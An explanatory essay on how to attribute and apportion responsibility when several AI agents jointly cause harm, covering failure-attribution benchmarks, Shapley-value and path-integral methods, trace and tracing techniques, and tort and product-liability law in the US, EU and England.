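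Naming every responsible agent and no others is also difficult. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on Aegis, a collection of conversations in which several agents may be at fault. It named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases, while blaming every agent was exactly right in 1.5%. But on a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. A company that looked only at the second measure could mistake blaming everyone for identifying the responsible agents.

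*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether a failure has only one correct attribution. It collects explanations from several experts and reports that models do better when the scoring accepts more than one valid explanation. This approach suits collective harms, but a list of reasonable explanations still doesn't show how much each agent contributed.

### Rerunning a simulation with safer actions

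In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Tang, Mei and colleagues measure contributions without looking for a mistake. They studied three simulations in which language models play the participants. In an economy, 10 agents decide whether to work and how much to spend. In a stock market, 10 agents trade 10 indices, and in a social network, 20 agents post and react to one another. They measured how unpredictable inflation and market returns became, and how far apart the agents' opinions moved. An extreme event occurs when one of these measures passes a threshold set by experts.

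They calculate Shapley values with each action, rather than each agent, as a player. An average run of the economy has about 340 actions, far too many to try every combination, so they estimate the values by sampling.

1. They replace every action with a safe one chosen by experts. In the economy, the agent works and consumes at a fixed rate of 0.8. In the market it holds its shares, and in the social network it does nothing.
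2. They restore the actual actions one at a time in a random order. After each one they rerun the simulation and record how much the risk changes.
3. They repeat this with many random orders and average the changes for each action.

Tang and colleagues checked the estimates by running small versions of the economy and the market with four agents and five time steps. That makes 20 actions, few enough to calculate the exact values. The table gives the range of average results across five models, where 1 means the estimated scores are in exactly the right proportions.

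| Random orders sampled | Similarity to the exact values |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.663 to 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.950 to 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 to 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 to 1.000 |

The main results are based on 1,000 orders. The runs used for those results had at least 13 times as many actions as the small versions, so their estimates may be less accurate.

The risk formed much earlier in the economy than in the market or the social network. Tang and colleagues found the point by which the agents' actions had contributed 90% of the threshold level of risk. In the economy, 46% to 79% of the run remained at that point, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 22% in the market and less than 2% in the social network. In a 34-step run of the economy, that point would fall between step 7 and step 18, so an investigator who examined only the last few actions before the crisis would miss most of what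 produced it.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives these events, but their figures support a weaker claim. They use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every agent contributes equally and close to 1 when a single agent in a large group contributes everything. The averages for the economy and the market range from 0.43 to 0.61, the same as if four to six of the ten agents contributed everything in equal shares. The social network's averages, from 0.33 to 0.40, correspond to equal shares among 12 or 13 of 20 agents. The coefficient also does not distinguish agents that raised the risk from agents that lowered it, so some of the agents with large contributions may have made the crisis less likely.

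The Shapley scores seem useful. When the researchers replaced the ten highest-scoring actions in the market with safe ones, the risk fell by 51% to 78%. They also had a language model score the actions, as in Who&When. Replacing the ten actions it scored highest reduced the risk by 5% at most, and in one case increased it by 9%. The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley scores, because it uses the same simulator and safe actions that produced them. Still, it suggests that reading a trace is a poor way to find dangerous actions when each one looks ordinary.

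Results in the other simulations were less consistent. Replacing ten actions reduced the risk by 1% to 57% in the economy and by 9% to 40% in the social network. With one model in the economy, replacing only the top three actions raised the risk by 32%. An action's score is an average over many combinations, so it may not match the effect of removing only that action.

A high score is also a weak reason for blame. The safe action in the market is to hold, so an agent can receive a high score for an ordinary trade. In one example, a high-risk agent had instructions to follow a short-term investment strategy, while a low-risk agent had instructions to follow a long-term one. The person who wrote the high-risk agent's instructions may be more responsible than the agent.

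The reruns also don't let agents react, because each action is either the recorded one or the safe one. An agent that sold because prices were falling will still sell in a rerun where prices are steady. The same problem arose in the shared-capacity example, where B had a backlog and would have used any capacity that A left free. Another limit is that an investigator can't rerun a real stock market a thousand times.

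### Dividing an outcome among a million accounts

Even a simulation becomes slow to rerun when the group is very large. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a faster relative of the Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of players. Instead of adding agents in random orders, the investigator raises every agent's activity together, from nothing to its actual level, and adds up each agent's effect along the way. Mathematicians call this a path integral. If the baseline is zero and each agent has a single load, the formula is:

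share of *i* = load of *i* × the average, as *t* goes from 0 to 1, of the harm that one more unit from *i* would add when every agent sends *t* times its actual load

In the shared-capacity example, an extra unit does no harm until the agents reach 60% of their actual loads, because the total is still below 60. After that, every extra unit goes unserved. The average harm per extra unit is therefore 0.4, which gives shares of 20 for A, 12 for B and 8 for C, the same as dividing the harm in proportion to the loads. Unlike the ordinary Shapley shares, these don't change if A's deployer splits its work equally between two agents, because each has a share of 10 and the deployer's total stays at 20.

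The researchers applied the method to 1,671,587 accounts active on Bluesky, a social media platform, over 14 days in April 2026. They described each account by its followers, its posts on a topic and the replies it received, and combined their averages into a measure of how much attention the topic got. Calculating every account's share took about nine milliseconds, while estimating Shapley values by sampling took about 15 minutes on the same computer.

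The researchers then compared the full results with those from samples of 100 accounts. For a technology topic called Mythos, the 10% of accounts with the most followers had 24% of the total contribution at full scale. In samples drawn from the most visible 5% of accounts, that group's share was 48%. Sampling this way would be expected to exaggerate the share, but the researchers argue that small simulations often choose their participants in much the same way. Random samples of 100 tended to understate the share of the top accounts. In those samples, the top 1% had a share of 0.8%, compared with 3.7% at full scale.

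A company that keeps detailed logs only for its busiest agents could therefore easily overestimate their part in a harm. But the Bluesky results are about social media accounts, and the researchers explicitly do not claim counterfactual causation. Removing the accounts with the largest shares might not have reduced the attention in proportion to those shares. The shares also depend on a formula that the researchers chose. When they measured how unequal the accounts were instead of how much attention the topic got, the top 1% had a share of 9.7%. The shares in the shared-capacity example are easier to interpret because the formula there describes how the system fails.

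### What a trace must contain

Chen and colleagues' traces are a good starting point for deciding what to record. Each trace includes the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and a description of the system with its code. For every step, it includes the step's place in the order, the agent that acted, and everything the agent received and produced. If the agent used a tool, the trace also includes the request, the result and whether the call succeeded.

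Without the agents' inputs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% for agents and from 30% to 19% for steps. Without the description of the task and the system, it fell to 57% and 23%. Inputs matter even more for assigning blame, because they show what an agent knew. If C's trace contained only its outputs, an investigator could not tell whether C had been warned that the system was already over capacity.

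Investigating a collective harm requires further records. If three firms keep the traces of A, B and C, an investigator can't tell from the step numbers whose work arrived first. The investigator would need times from a common clock, the load on the shared system at each moment, the limits in force and any warnings the system sent. It would also help to know which jobs could have waited.

Firms may be reluctant to share full records, since prompts and inputs can contain personal data or trade secrets. Chen and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive fields or replacing them with coded values. A firm could then release only the times and sizes of its agents' requests. That would be enough to calculate Shapley shares for an overload, but not to decide who ignored a warning.

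### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even good records are of little use to a victim who doesn't know who holds them. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company can see the requests but not the account behind them. The vendor that hosts the agent's language model has a log linked to the account, but can't easily tell which of its many sessions caused the trouble. In 2026, the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. The source of the intrusion became clear only when the two investigations connected.

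Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker for the agent to read. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, might put an unusual reference code in a support message or on a web page and note when the agent reads it. The investigator then asks model vendors to search their logs for the code within a narrow period around that time. A vendor that finds the code can identify the agent's account and warn the owner or suspend the account.

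An operator who wants to stay hidden could have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. To counter this, the investigator uses a secret combination of features that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each feature is common, but few sessions will contain most of the combination in the same short period. An operator who removed every feature that might be a marker would also remove information the agent needs for its task. Chocron and colleagues report that simple codes gave near-perfect detection when operators did not try to evade it, and that the combinations remained effective when operators did try.

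The method works only if a vendor hosts the model, keeps logs and cooperates. The agent must also read something after the investigator gets involved, so the method is little help if the agent has already stopped running.

If A, B and C had overloaded a public website, its owner could use markers to find the three accounts, but might have to ask three different vendors. Chocron and colleagues expect vendors to answer only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, and the owner would find it harder to show that basis for an agent that sent the site a modest number of ordinary requests. If a thousand small agents had caused the overload, the owner would need to make that case a thousand times or persuade vendors that the overload itself is sufficient grounds.

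## How do courts treat a harm with several causes?

Victims who know whose agents were involved can ask a court to make the owners pay. When a harm has several causes, courts have relaxed the but-for test where it would let careless people escape liability. Most of these exceptions don't apply to a defendant who took reasonable care, however much that defendant contributed to the harm. If every action was acceptable, a victim usually has to rely on a contract, the law of nuisance or strict liability, which applies even to people who were not at fault.

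### What a victim has to prove

If no contract covers the harm, the victim normally sues for negligence. In American and English law, this claim has five parts.

- Duty: the defendant owed the victim reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- Factual cause: the breach contributed to the harm, which usually means that it passes the but-for test.
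- Legal cause: the harm was one of the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless.
- Damage: the victim suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove every part of it, including that the carelessness caused the harm. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a nurse practitioner had attributed a patient's breathlessness to asthma and allergies. The patient had blood clots in her lungs, and she died four years later, aged 43. A medical expert testified that the disease was already so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had carelessly missed the clots but that this had not caused the death, so the nurse practitioner was not liable.

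*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) explains that, to apply the but-for test, a court imagines that the defendant had been just careful enough and changes nothing else. In the shared-capacity example, this makes C a factual cause of 20 unserved units if it ignored a warning that the system was already full. But if it was reasonable for A to send 50 units, the court has no conduct to correct, so A's deployer is not liable in negligence, even though the overload would not have happened without A.

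Keeping to a limit does not prove that a deployer was careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs each lost a barge in a storm off the American coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. No law required radios and most tug owners did not supply them, but the court held the owner liable because a careful owner would have supplied them. Similarly, a deployer that knew the shared system was struggling could not defend itself just by showing that its agent kept to its limit of 50.

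Whether a victim can recover also depends on the kind of loss. Courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so a firm whose jobs were never run would probably need a contract to recover anything. A patient injured because the system dropped an urgent scan would have a better claim.

### More causes than the harm needed

The classic American case of overdetermination is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). The railway started a fire that merged with another and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done the same damage alone, so the railway's fire failed the but-for test. The court still held the railway liable. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), the case has for generations stood for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable for one of several sufficient causes.

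The American Law Institute adopted this rule as § 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Its commentary extends the rule to acts that are sufficient only in combination, much as the NESS test does. Ferey and Dehez discuss one of its illustrations, in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain and it rolls over the edge. One person leaning could not have moved the car, but any two could have. All three are factual causes, though none was necessary.

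Ferey and Dehez also describe a case much like the shared-capacity example. Three firms carelessly pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, where anything over 75 kills the fish. Only the largest polluter is liable under the but-for test. Under § 27 all three are causes, because either smaller amount is enough to kill the fish when combined with the 50.

The Institute took no position in its commentary on whether a court may count only part of one party's contribution to a harm, and left that question to future courts. Suppose that a server crashes above 60 units, and that A sends 65 while C sends 20. C's jobs are necessary to a sufficient set only if the court may count just part of A's load, say 45 units.

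The Massachusetts court called cases with several sufficient causes "exceedingly rare". They may become more common as more agents share the same systems.

Very small contributions need a further rule. Robertson imagines eight people carelessly leaning on a car. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to push it over the edge, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Harriet and any three others together supply exactly 100%, so she is a factual cause under § 27. Robertson thinks this shows that § 27 is too broad. The Institute addressed the problem in § 36, which excuses a trivial contributor to an overdetermined harm at the stage of legal cause. The law firm Morrison Mahoney likewise describes the rule as a limit on the scope of liability.

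Harriet escapes liability on either view, and the victim can still sue the other seven. A harm caused entirely by tiny contributions is more difficult. If a thousand firms each carelessly deploy one agent that sends a tenth of a unit, a literal reading of § 36 could excuse all of them.

Overdetermination can also arise when two people fail to prevent the same harm. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company had rented out a car with no working brakes, and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. Neither working brakes nor an attempt to brake would alone have made a difference. The Alabama court cleared the company, and Robertson points out that its reasoning would have cleared the driver as well. The legal scholar William Prosser thought this badly wrong. He proposed holding each of them liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other, but few judges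 have adopted this approach. The same problem would arise if a firm's overload alarm was broken and the engineer who should have been watching it was asleep.

### When nobody can tell whose carelessness caused the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not show which of them had fired it. Normally he would have lost against both, because a victim must show that a defendant was more likely than not to have caused the harm, and here the chances were even. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable.

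A draft of § 28 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) applies this rule only if the victim sues everyone who might have caused the harm and proves that each of them acted wrongfully and exposed the victim to a risk.

The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) developed a tumour many years after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she did not know which of them had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue without including every company, as long as those she sued together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. If many victims sued, each company's total payments would roughly match the harm its own pills had caused.

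Market-share liability works only if all the products are about equally dangerous, as pills made to the same formula are. It would suit copies of one AI model better than a mixture of agents with different instructions and tools. Robertson notes that the Restatement's drafters already wrote of the doctrine's "declining significance."

English judges faced a similar problem with asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors could not tell which exposure had caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a worker only had to show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

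The worker in *Barker v Corus* (2006) had worked with asbestos for two companies and also for himself. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable even if some of the exposure was nobody else's fault, but only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament passed a law that made such employers liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

In all these cases, the court placed the burden of uncertainty on people who had breached a duty, or whom the victim accused of doing so. Summers could not have used the rule against a hunter who had fired carefully. The other fire in *Anderson* may have been an accident, and no employer was responsible for Barker's own exposure, but the railway and the employer were still at fault. In the shared-capacity example, by contrast, the logs show exactly what each agent sent, and all three loads would count as causes under § 27,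 but that does not help the victim if the three deployers took reasonable care. The victim's best negligence claim may be against the firm that set the limits.

### Acceptable acts that add up to a wrong

A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land. Judges look mainly at what the neighbour has to put up with, so a business can create a nuisance even if it operates carefully.

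In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival businesses near a common ran merry-go-rounds with loud organs. A neighbour sought an injunction, a court order to stop, against both. Mellish argued that if neither organ was loud enough to be a nuisance by itself, neither owner could be a wrongdoer because of their combined noise. Mr Justice Chitty rejected this argument and held that the court could restrain each owner's share of the noise if the total was a nuisance and each knew what the other was doing. He cited an earlier judge's example of people leaving wheelbarrows on a path. One wheelbarrow may be no trouble, but a hundred can block the way, and no owner can defend himself by saying that his wheelbarrow did no harm by itself.

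An injunction suits this kind of case because the court does not have to decide how much of the past harm each party caused. But courts can also award damages. In *Coventry v Lawrence*, about the noise from a stadium and a motor-racing track, the UK Supreme Court restored an order that limited the noise and made each of two defendants pay about £10,350 in damages. The trial judge had dismissed the claims against the landlords, so a party is not necessarily liable for providing the place where others make the noise.

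Courts have treated pollution similarly. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York case, each of 26 mill owners had discharged a "merely nominal" amount of waste into a creek, and the total made it stink. The judge held them liable because each knew that the combined discharges would ruin the creek. If necessary, he said, a court could infer that they were acting together. Robertson says this stretches the idea of joint action "pretty far", since the mill owners had no agreement.

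But nuisance law protects land, and a data centre's customers do not own the land it stands on. *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) is a closer match. Bidder's Edge ran a program that collected auction listings by sending eBay's website up to 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. The judge ordered it to stop, partly because other companies might do the same if he allowed it, and together they could overwhelm the site. However, eBay had told Bidder's Edge not to access its site, whereas A, B and C had permission to use the shared system. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that this kind of claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system.

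Strict liability removes the need to prove a breach. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, a landowner can be liable for cleanup costs without having spilled anything. An ordinary server request is not abnormally dangerous and involves no hazardous waste, so A, B and C's deployers would probably face strict liability only if a legislature imposed it.

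### Does it matter what the defendants knew about one another?

Knowledge was part of the reason for liability in both *Lambton* and *Warren*. It also matters in negligence, because reasonable care depends on what other people are doing. A driver may safely take a 12-tonne lorry over a bridge that can carry 20 tonnes, but it would be careless to follow another 12-tonne lorry onto it.

Similarly, sending C's 20 units is harmless on a quiet morning but careless if C's deployer knows that the system is full. The deployer cannot avoid liability simply by choosing not to check, because negligence also covers risks that a reasonable person would have noticed. A firm that connects its agent to a shared system knows that other customers use it, but may not know how much work they will send at nine o'clock. A court would have to decide whether the firm should have found out.

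Knowledge helps less in deciding who should cut back. Suppose all three deployers learn on Monday that their agents will send 100 units on Tuesday, and 40 have to be held back. A could hold back all 40, or B and C could hold back 20 each. The order in *Lambton* restrained each owner with respect to his own noise, which leaves open who should cut back. The organ owners could have taken turns, and so could the agents if their work can wait. If it can't, the court has to choose a baseline for each agent, such as an equal share of the capacity or an equal percentage cut.

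The reasoning in *Lambton* does not clearly apply if no defendant knew or should have known about the others. The victim can fix this for future harm by complaining to all of them, but damages for past harm are harder to justify.

### Who pays, and how much

If several defendants are liable, the court must decide whether the harm is divisible, meaning that there is a reasonable way to tell which part each defendant caused. If one firm's agent deletes a customer's photographs and another firm's agent deletes the customer's invoices, each firm pays for what its own agent deleted.

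*Maddux v. Donaldson* (1961) shows how a court can treat a harm that nobody can divide between its causes. A truck skidded into Mrs Maddux's car, which led to a second collision about 30 seconds later. She had several broken bones, and either impact could have caused all her injuries. The trial judge dismissed her claim against the driver in the second collision because she could not show which injuries he had caused. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the dismissal and held that if a jury could not reasonably divide the injuries, each driver was liable for all of them.

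Two years later, in *Newbury v. Vogel*, the Colorado Supreme Court extended this approach to a victim whose injury had aggravated an existing disease. The careless defendant had to pay for the whole disability if nobody could separate the two causes. Robertson finds this harder to justify than *Maddux* because the defendant pays for harm that was partly nobody's fault. If other courts follow Colorado, one careless deployer could have to pay for the whole harm even though several careful deployers also contributed to it.

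The 40 unserved units are partly divisible. A, B and C can have caused at most 40, 30 and 20 of them respectively, which are their but-for effects, but these limits allow more than one way to divide the harm.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the whole loss from any defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. The difference matters most when a defendant cannot pay.

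Suppose the deployers of A, B and C are all liable, each unserved unit costs the victim a dollar, and the court uses the Shapley shares of $18.33, $13.33 and $8.33. A's deployer has only $10. In the table, the deployers of B and C are assumed to cover the shortfall under joint and several liability in proportion to their own shares.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
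| A's deployer pays | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| B's deployer pays | $13.33 | $18.46 |
| C's deployer pays | $8.33 | $11.54 |
| Victim recovers | $31.67 | $40.00 |

Several liability leaves the victim $8.33 short. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* describes the same problem for two firms that each owe half the cost of an environmental harm. Joint and several liability makes B's and C's deployers cover the remaining $30 between them. The victim could also collect all $30 from B's deployer, which would then have to recover C's part from C's deployer. B's and C's deployers would still have a claim against A's deployer, but they would recover nothing unless A's deployer found more money.

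The usual argument for joint and several liability is that wrongdoers, rather than their victim, should bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. This is persuasive if all the defendants were careless, but much less so if C's deployer did nothing wrong, because an innocent small contributor would then have to cover an insolvent larger one's share. Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability even for careless defendants, often by capping what some of them owe at their percentage of fault.

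Some rules specify how defendants divide liability. In an introduction to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's article on apportionment, Bruno Deffains describes a French rule under which people who are liable without fault share the cost according to each one's causal role or, failing that, equally. If some were at fault, the seriousness of the fault also counts. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules that legal scholars published in 2005, presume equal shares if several activities probably contributed to a harm but none caused all of it or any identifiable part. Equal shares would make sense for a thousand similar agents but would suit A and C poorly, because A sent two and a half times as much as C.

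### Do courts already use the Shapley value?

Ferey and Dehez argue that courts sometimes unknowingly divide damages as a weighted Shapley value would. Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

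The Court of Appeal divided the loss into £53,945 for the fall, for which the bank alone was responsible, and £112,008 for the amputation, for which the bank and the trust were both responsible. The bank shared responsibility for the amputation because Mrs Webb would not have been in hospital without the fall. The court assigned 25% of the amputation loss to the bank and 75% to the trust, which brought the bank's total to £81,947 and the trust's to £84,006. A weighted Shapley value gives the same figures if the bank's weight is 0.25 and the trust's is 0.75. An unweighted Shapley value would have split the amputation loss equally, leaving the bank with £109,949 and the trust with £56,004.

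This is a helpful description of the judgment but weak evidence that judges generally follow the Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez assume that no group of defendants should pay less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm it added. They show that in cases like *Webb*, where each wrongdoer makes an earlier injury worse, any division within those limits matches a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. The judgment would still have fitted the theory if the bank had paid anything from £53,945 to £165,953. The judges' real decision was the 25%–75% split, and the theory does not explain why they chose it.

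No division satisfies both limits in the case of the two fires. Each fire alone would have destroyed the house, so each defendant should pay at least its full value, but the victim may recover that value only once. The ordinary Shapley value still gives a division, with each defendant paying half.

Ferey and Dehez also assume that every party acted wrongfully. They calculate what a group would have caused alone by imagining that everyone outside it had behaved lawfully. If all three deployers in the shared-capacity example did behave lawfully, imagining this changes nothing, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish between them. An investigator can still compare each agent's load with a baseline of zero, but there must then be some other legal reason to make the deployers pay.

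Even where the law does supply one, a court may prefer simpler arithmetic. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a Superfund case, two railways owned part of a polluted site where another company had handled farm chemicals. The trial judge noted that the railways' land made up 19% of the site, that the company had leased it for 45% of the time it operated there, and that two chemicals responsible for about two thirds of the contamination had leaked on it. He multiplied these figures to get about 6%, raised that by half to allow for error, and held the railways liable for 9% of the cost. The US Supreme Court upheld the result. A judge who reasoned this way about the shared-capacity example would probably divide the 40 units in proportion to the loads.

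## Who is liable when agents from several companies cause harm together?

When agents from several companies cause harm together, the company behind the orchestrator is often the easiest to hold liable, because its software combined the others' work. But the law in California, the European Union and England mostly assumes that somebody chose a system's parts beforehand, whereas an orchestrator may choose which other agents to use while it is running.

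Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks company X's orchestrator to get the corridor floors sealed and cut the electricity bill. The orchestrator finds two suitable agents online. Company Y's agent directs the building's cleaning robots and has them apply the sealant at 2 a.m., when the corridors are empty. Company Z's agent controls the ventilation and switches it off overnight for the same reason. Fumes build up, and a visitor sleeping in one of the flats ends up in hospital. All three agents performed as specified, since X promised only that its orchestrator would find a capable agent for each task. The visitor has no contract with any of the companies.

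### Can a company blame the AI?

If the visitor sues in California, the companies can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Civil Code section 1714.46, which the bill AB 316 introduced in January 2026, rules out that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. That covers X, Y and Z, which each developed an agent, and the building manager, who used at least the orchestrator.

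The visitor must still prove the rest of her claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025). To prove negligence, she might argue that X should have made its orchestrator check whether the jobs it assigned would conflict. X could reply that nobody could have foreseen this combination, and Y and Z could reply that they had no way of knowing about each other.

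They can still make all of these arguments. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. According to a floor analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316*, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify the point. The final text expressly allows all three kinds of evidence.

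When three companies' systems interact, AB 316 on its face takes the defence away from all of them. In a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which company loses the defence, but its lack of a rule for dividing liability between them is a more serious gap.

Defendants had little success blaming the AI even before AB 316. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $812. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument. But Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website, so the case offers little guidance on whether X is liable for Y's agent.

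### Suing over a defective product

The visitor may do better in the European Union, where she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The old Directive of 1985 still covers earlier products, but it is less certain whether it treats software as a product.

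The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) may cover an older agent if its developer changes it enough. The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, treat a substantially modified product as new from the time of the change. They also count software as a product even if customers access it only over the internet.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Performing as specified is therefore no defence if the specification was unsafe. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products people are likely to use with the product. The visitor could argue that X's orchestrator was defective because it never compared the two jobs, and that Z's agent was defective because it never checked whether anything in the building needed fresh air.

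She would probably struggle to prove this from her hospital bed, so the Directive makes it easier in several ways.

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. Courts can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
- If a defendant does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
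- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. X could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard, because people have long known that sealants give off fumes.

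If X and Z are both liable, their liability is joint and several, so the visitor could collect all of her losses, say €90,000, from X. X can't use a contract to limit what it owes her. However, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree to waive its right to recover from that firm. If Z is small enough and X has made such an agreement, X bears the whole €90,000. X might make this agreement without anybody there reading it, if its orchestrator accepts Z's standard terms while running.

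The Directive compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury and damage to private property. Firms whose jobs went unserved in the shared-capacity example would therefore get nothing. Its liability rules cover manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so the visitor would normally have to sue the building manager under national negligence law.

The AI Liability Directive, a second EU law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with that claim. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) explains that the directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality for victims of AI systems. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, so the visitor has to rely on each country's ordinary rules.

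### The same accident in England

English law has no special statute for this accident, so the visitor would rely mainly on negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. This statement of how existing law applies does not bind the courts, but there are few decided cases to rely on instead.

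The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, quotes its main conclusion about AI that acts autonomously, which is that a developer, a deployer or both are highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" strengthen the visitor's case, because X could have predicted that an orchestrator that assigns jobs separately would sometimes assign two that clash, even if nobody there could have predicted fumes in this building on this night. The result would also depend on how much supervision the manager should have exercised.

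Contracts matter more between the companies. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence applying where there is no contract. X may have a contract with the building manager that determines which of them ultimately pays, but it may have no such contract with Y or Z.

Strict product liability is narrower in England than under the new EU rules. Burges Salmon explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that it currently covers AI in physical products such as robots, but that purely software AI is unlikely to count as goods. If Z had sold its agent inside a ventilation controller, the visitor might not have to prove carelessness. Because Z supplied the same program online, she probably would. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

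The final statement also discusses cases in which several wrongdoers contribute to a harm and none of them passes the but-for test. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes how a court could then hold each liable for a "material contribution". The visitor's case passes the but-for test, because she would have been unharmed without the sealant or if the fans had stayed on. Her difficulty is showing that Y or Z did anything wrong.

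### When nobody chose Y or Z

Custers and colleagues use the example of an aircraft to show how the law normally makes one company liable for parts from many suppliers. The aircraft manufacturer selects the engines and tests them before anyone flies. If an engine fails, the airline can hold the manufacturer liable without finding out who made the engine, and the manufacturer can then claim against its supplier.

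American product law has a matching rule for suppliers, the component-parts doctrine. The maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a dangerous product that somebody else designed around it. The doctrine would protect Y and Z if X counts as the designer of the whole. But nobody at X selected their agents or tested them together, and Anita Srinivasan doubts whether a court would call X the "assembler" of a product whose parts were combined automatically while it was running. There is a good argument that a court should, because X wrote the procedure that selected the agents and could have restricted it.

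In the EU, X is liable for defects in Y's agent, as well as in its own orchestrator, if Y's agent was within X's control. The Directive and its recitals are clear about whether X has control in some arrangements but not in others.

| How X's orchestrator came to work with Y's agent | Within X's control? |
|---|---|
| X presents Y's agent as part of its own product | Yes |
| The orchestrator picks Y's agent from a list that X has approved | Probably |
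| The building manager connects Y's agent, and X merely makes this possible | No |
| The orchestrator finds Y's agent in an open directory | Unclear |

The last arrangement is unclear because just making a connection possible does not count as consenting to it, but here X's own software made the connection. The uncertainty matters less if the defect was that the orchestrator never compared the two jobs, because X is then liable for its own product whoever controlled Y's agent. It would matter much more if Y's agent had chosen a poisonous sealant.

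Employer-style liability is harder to apply. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court could use this rule only by analogy. It would also have to decide whether Y's agent was working for the manager, who started the job, for X, whose orchestrator gave the instruction, or for Y, which determined how the agent works.

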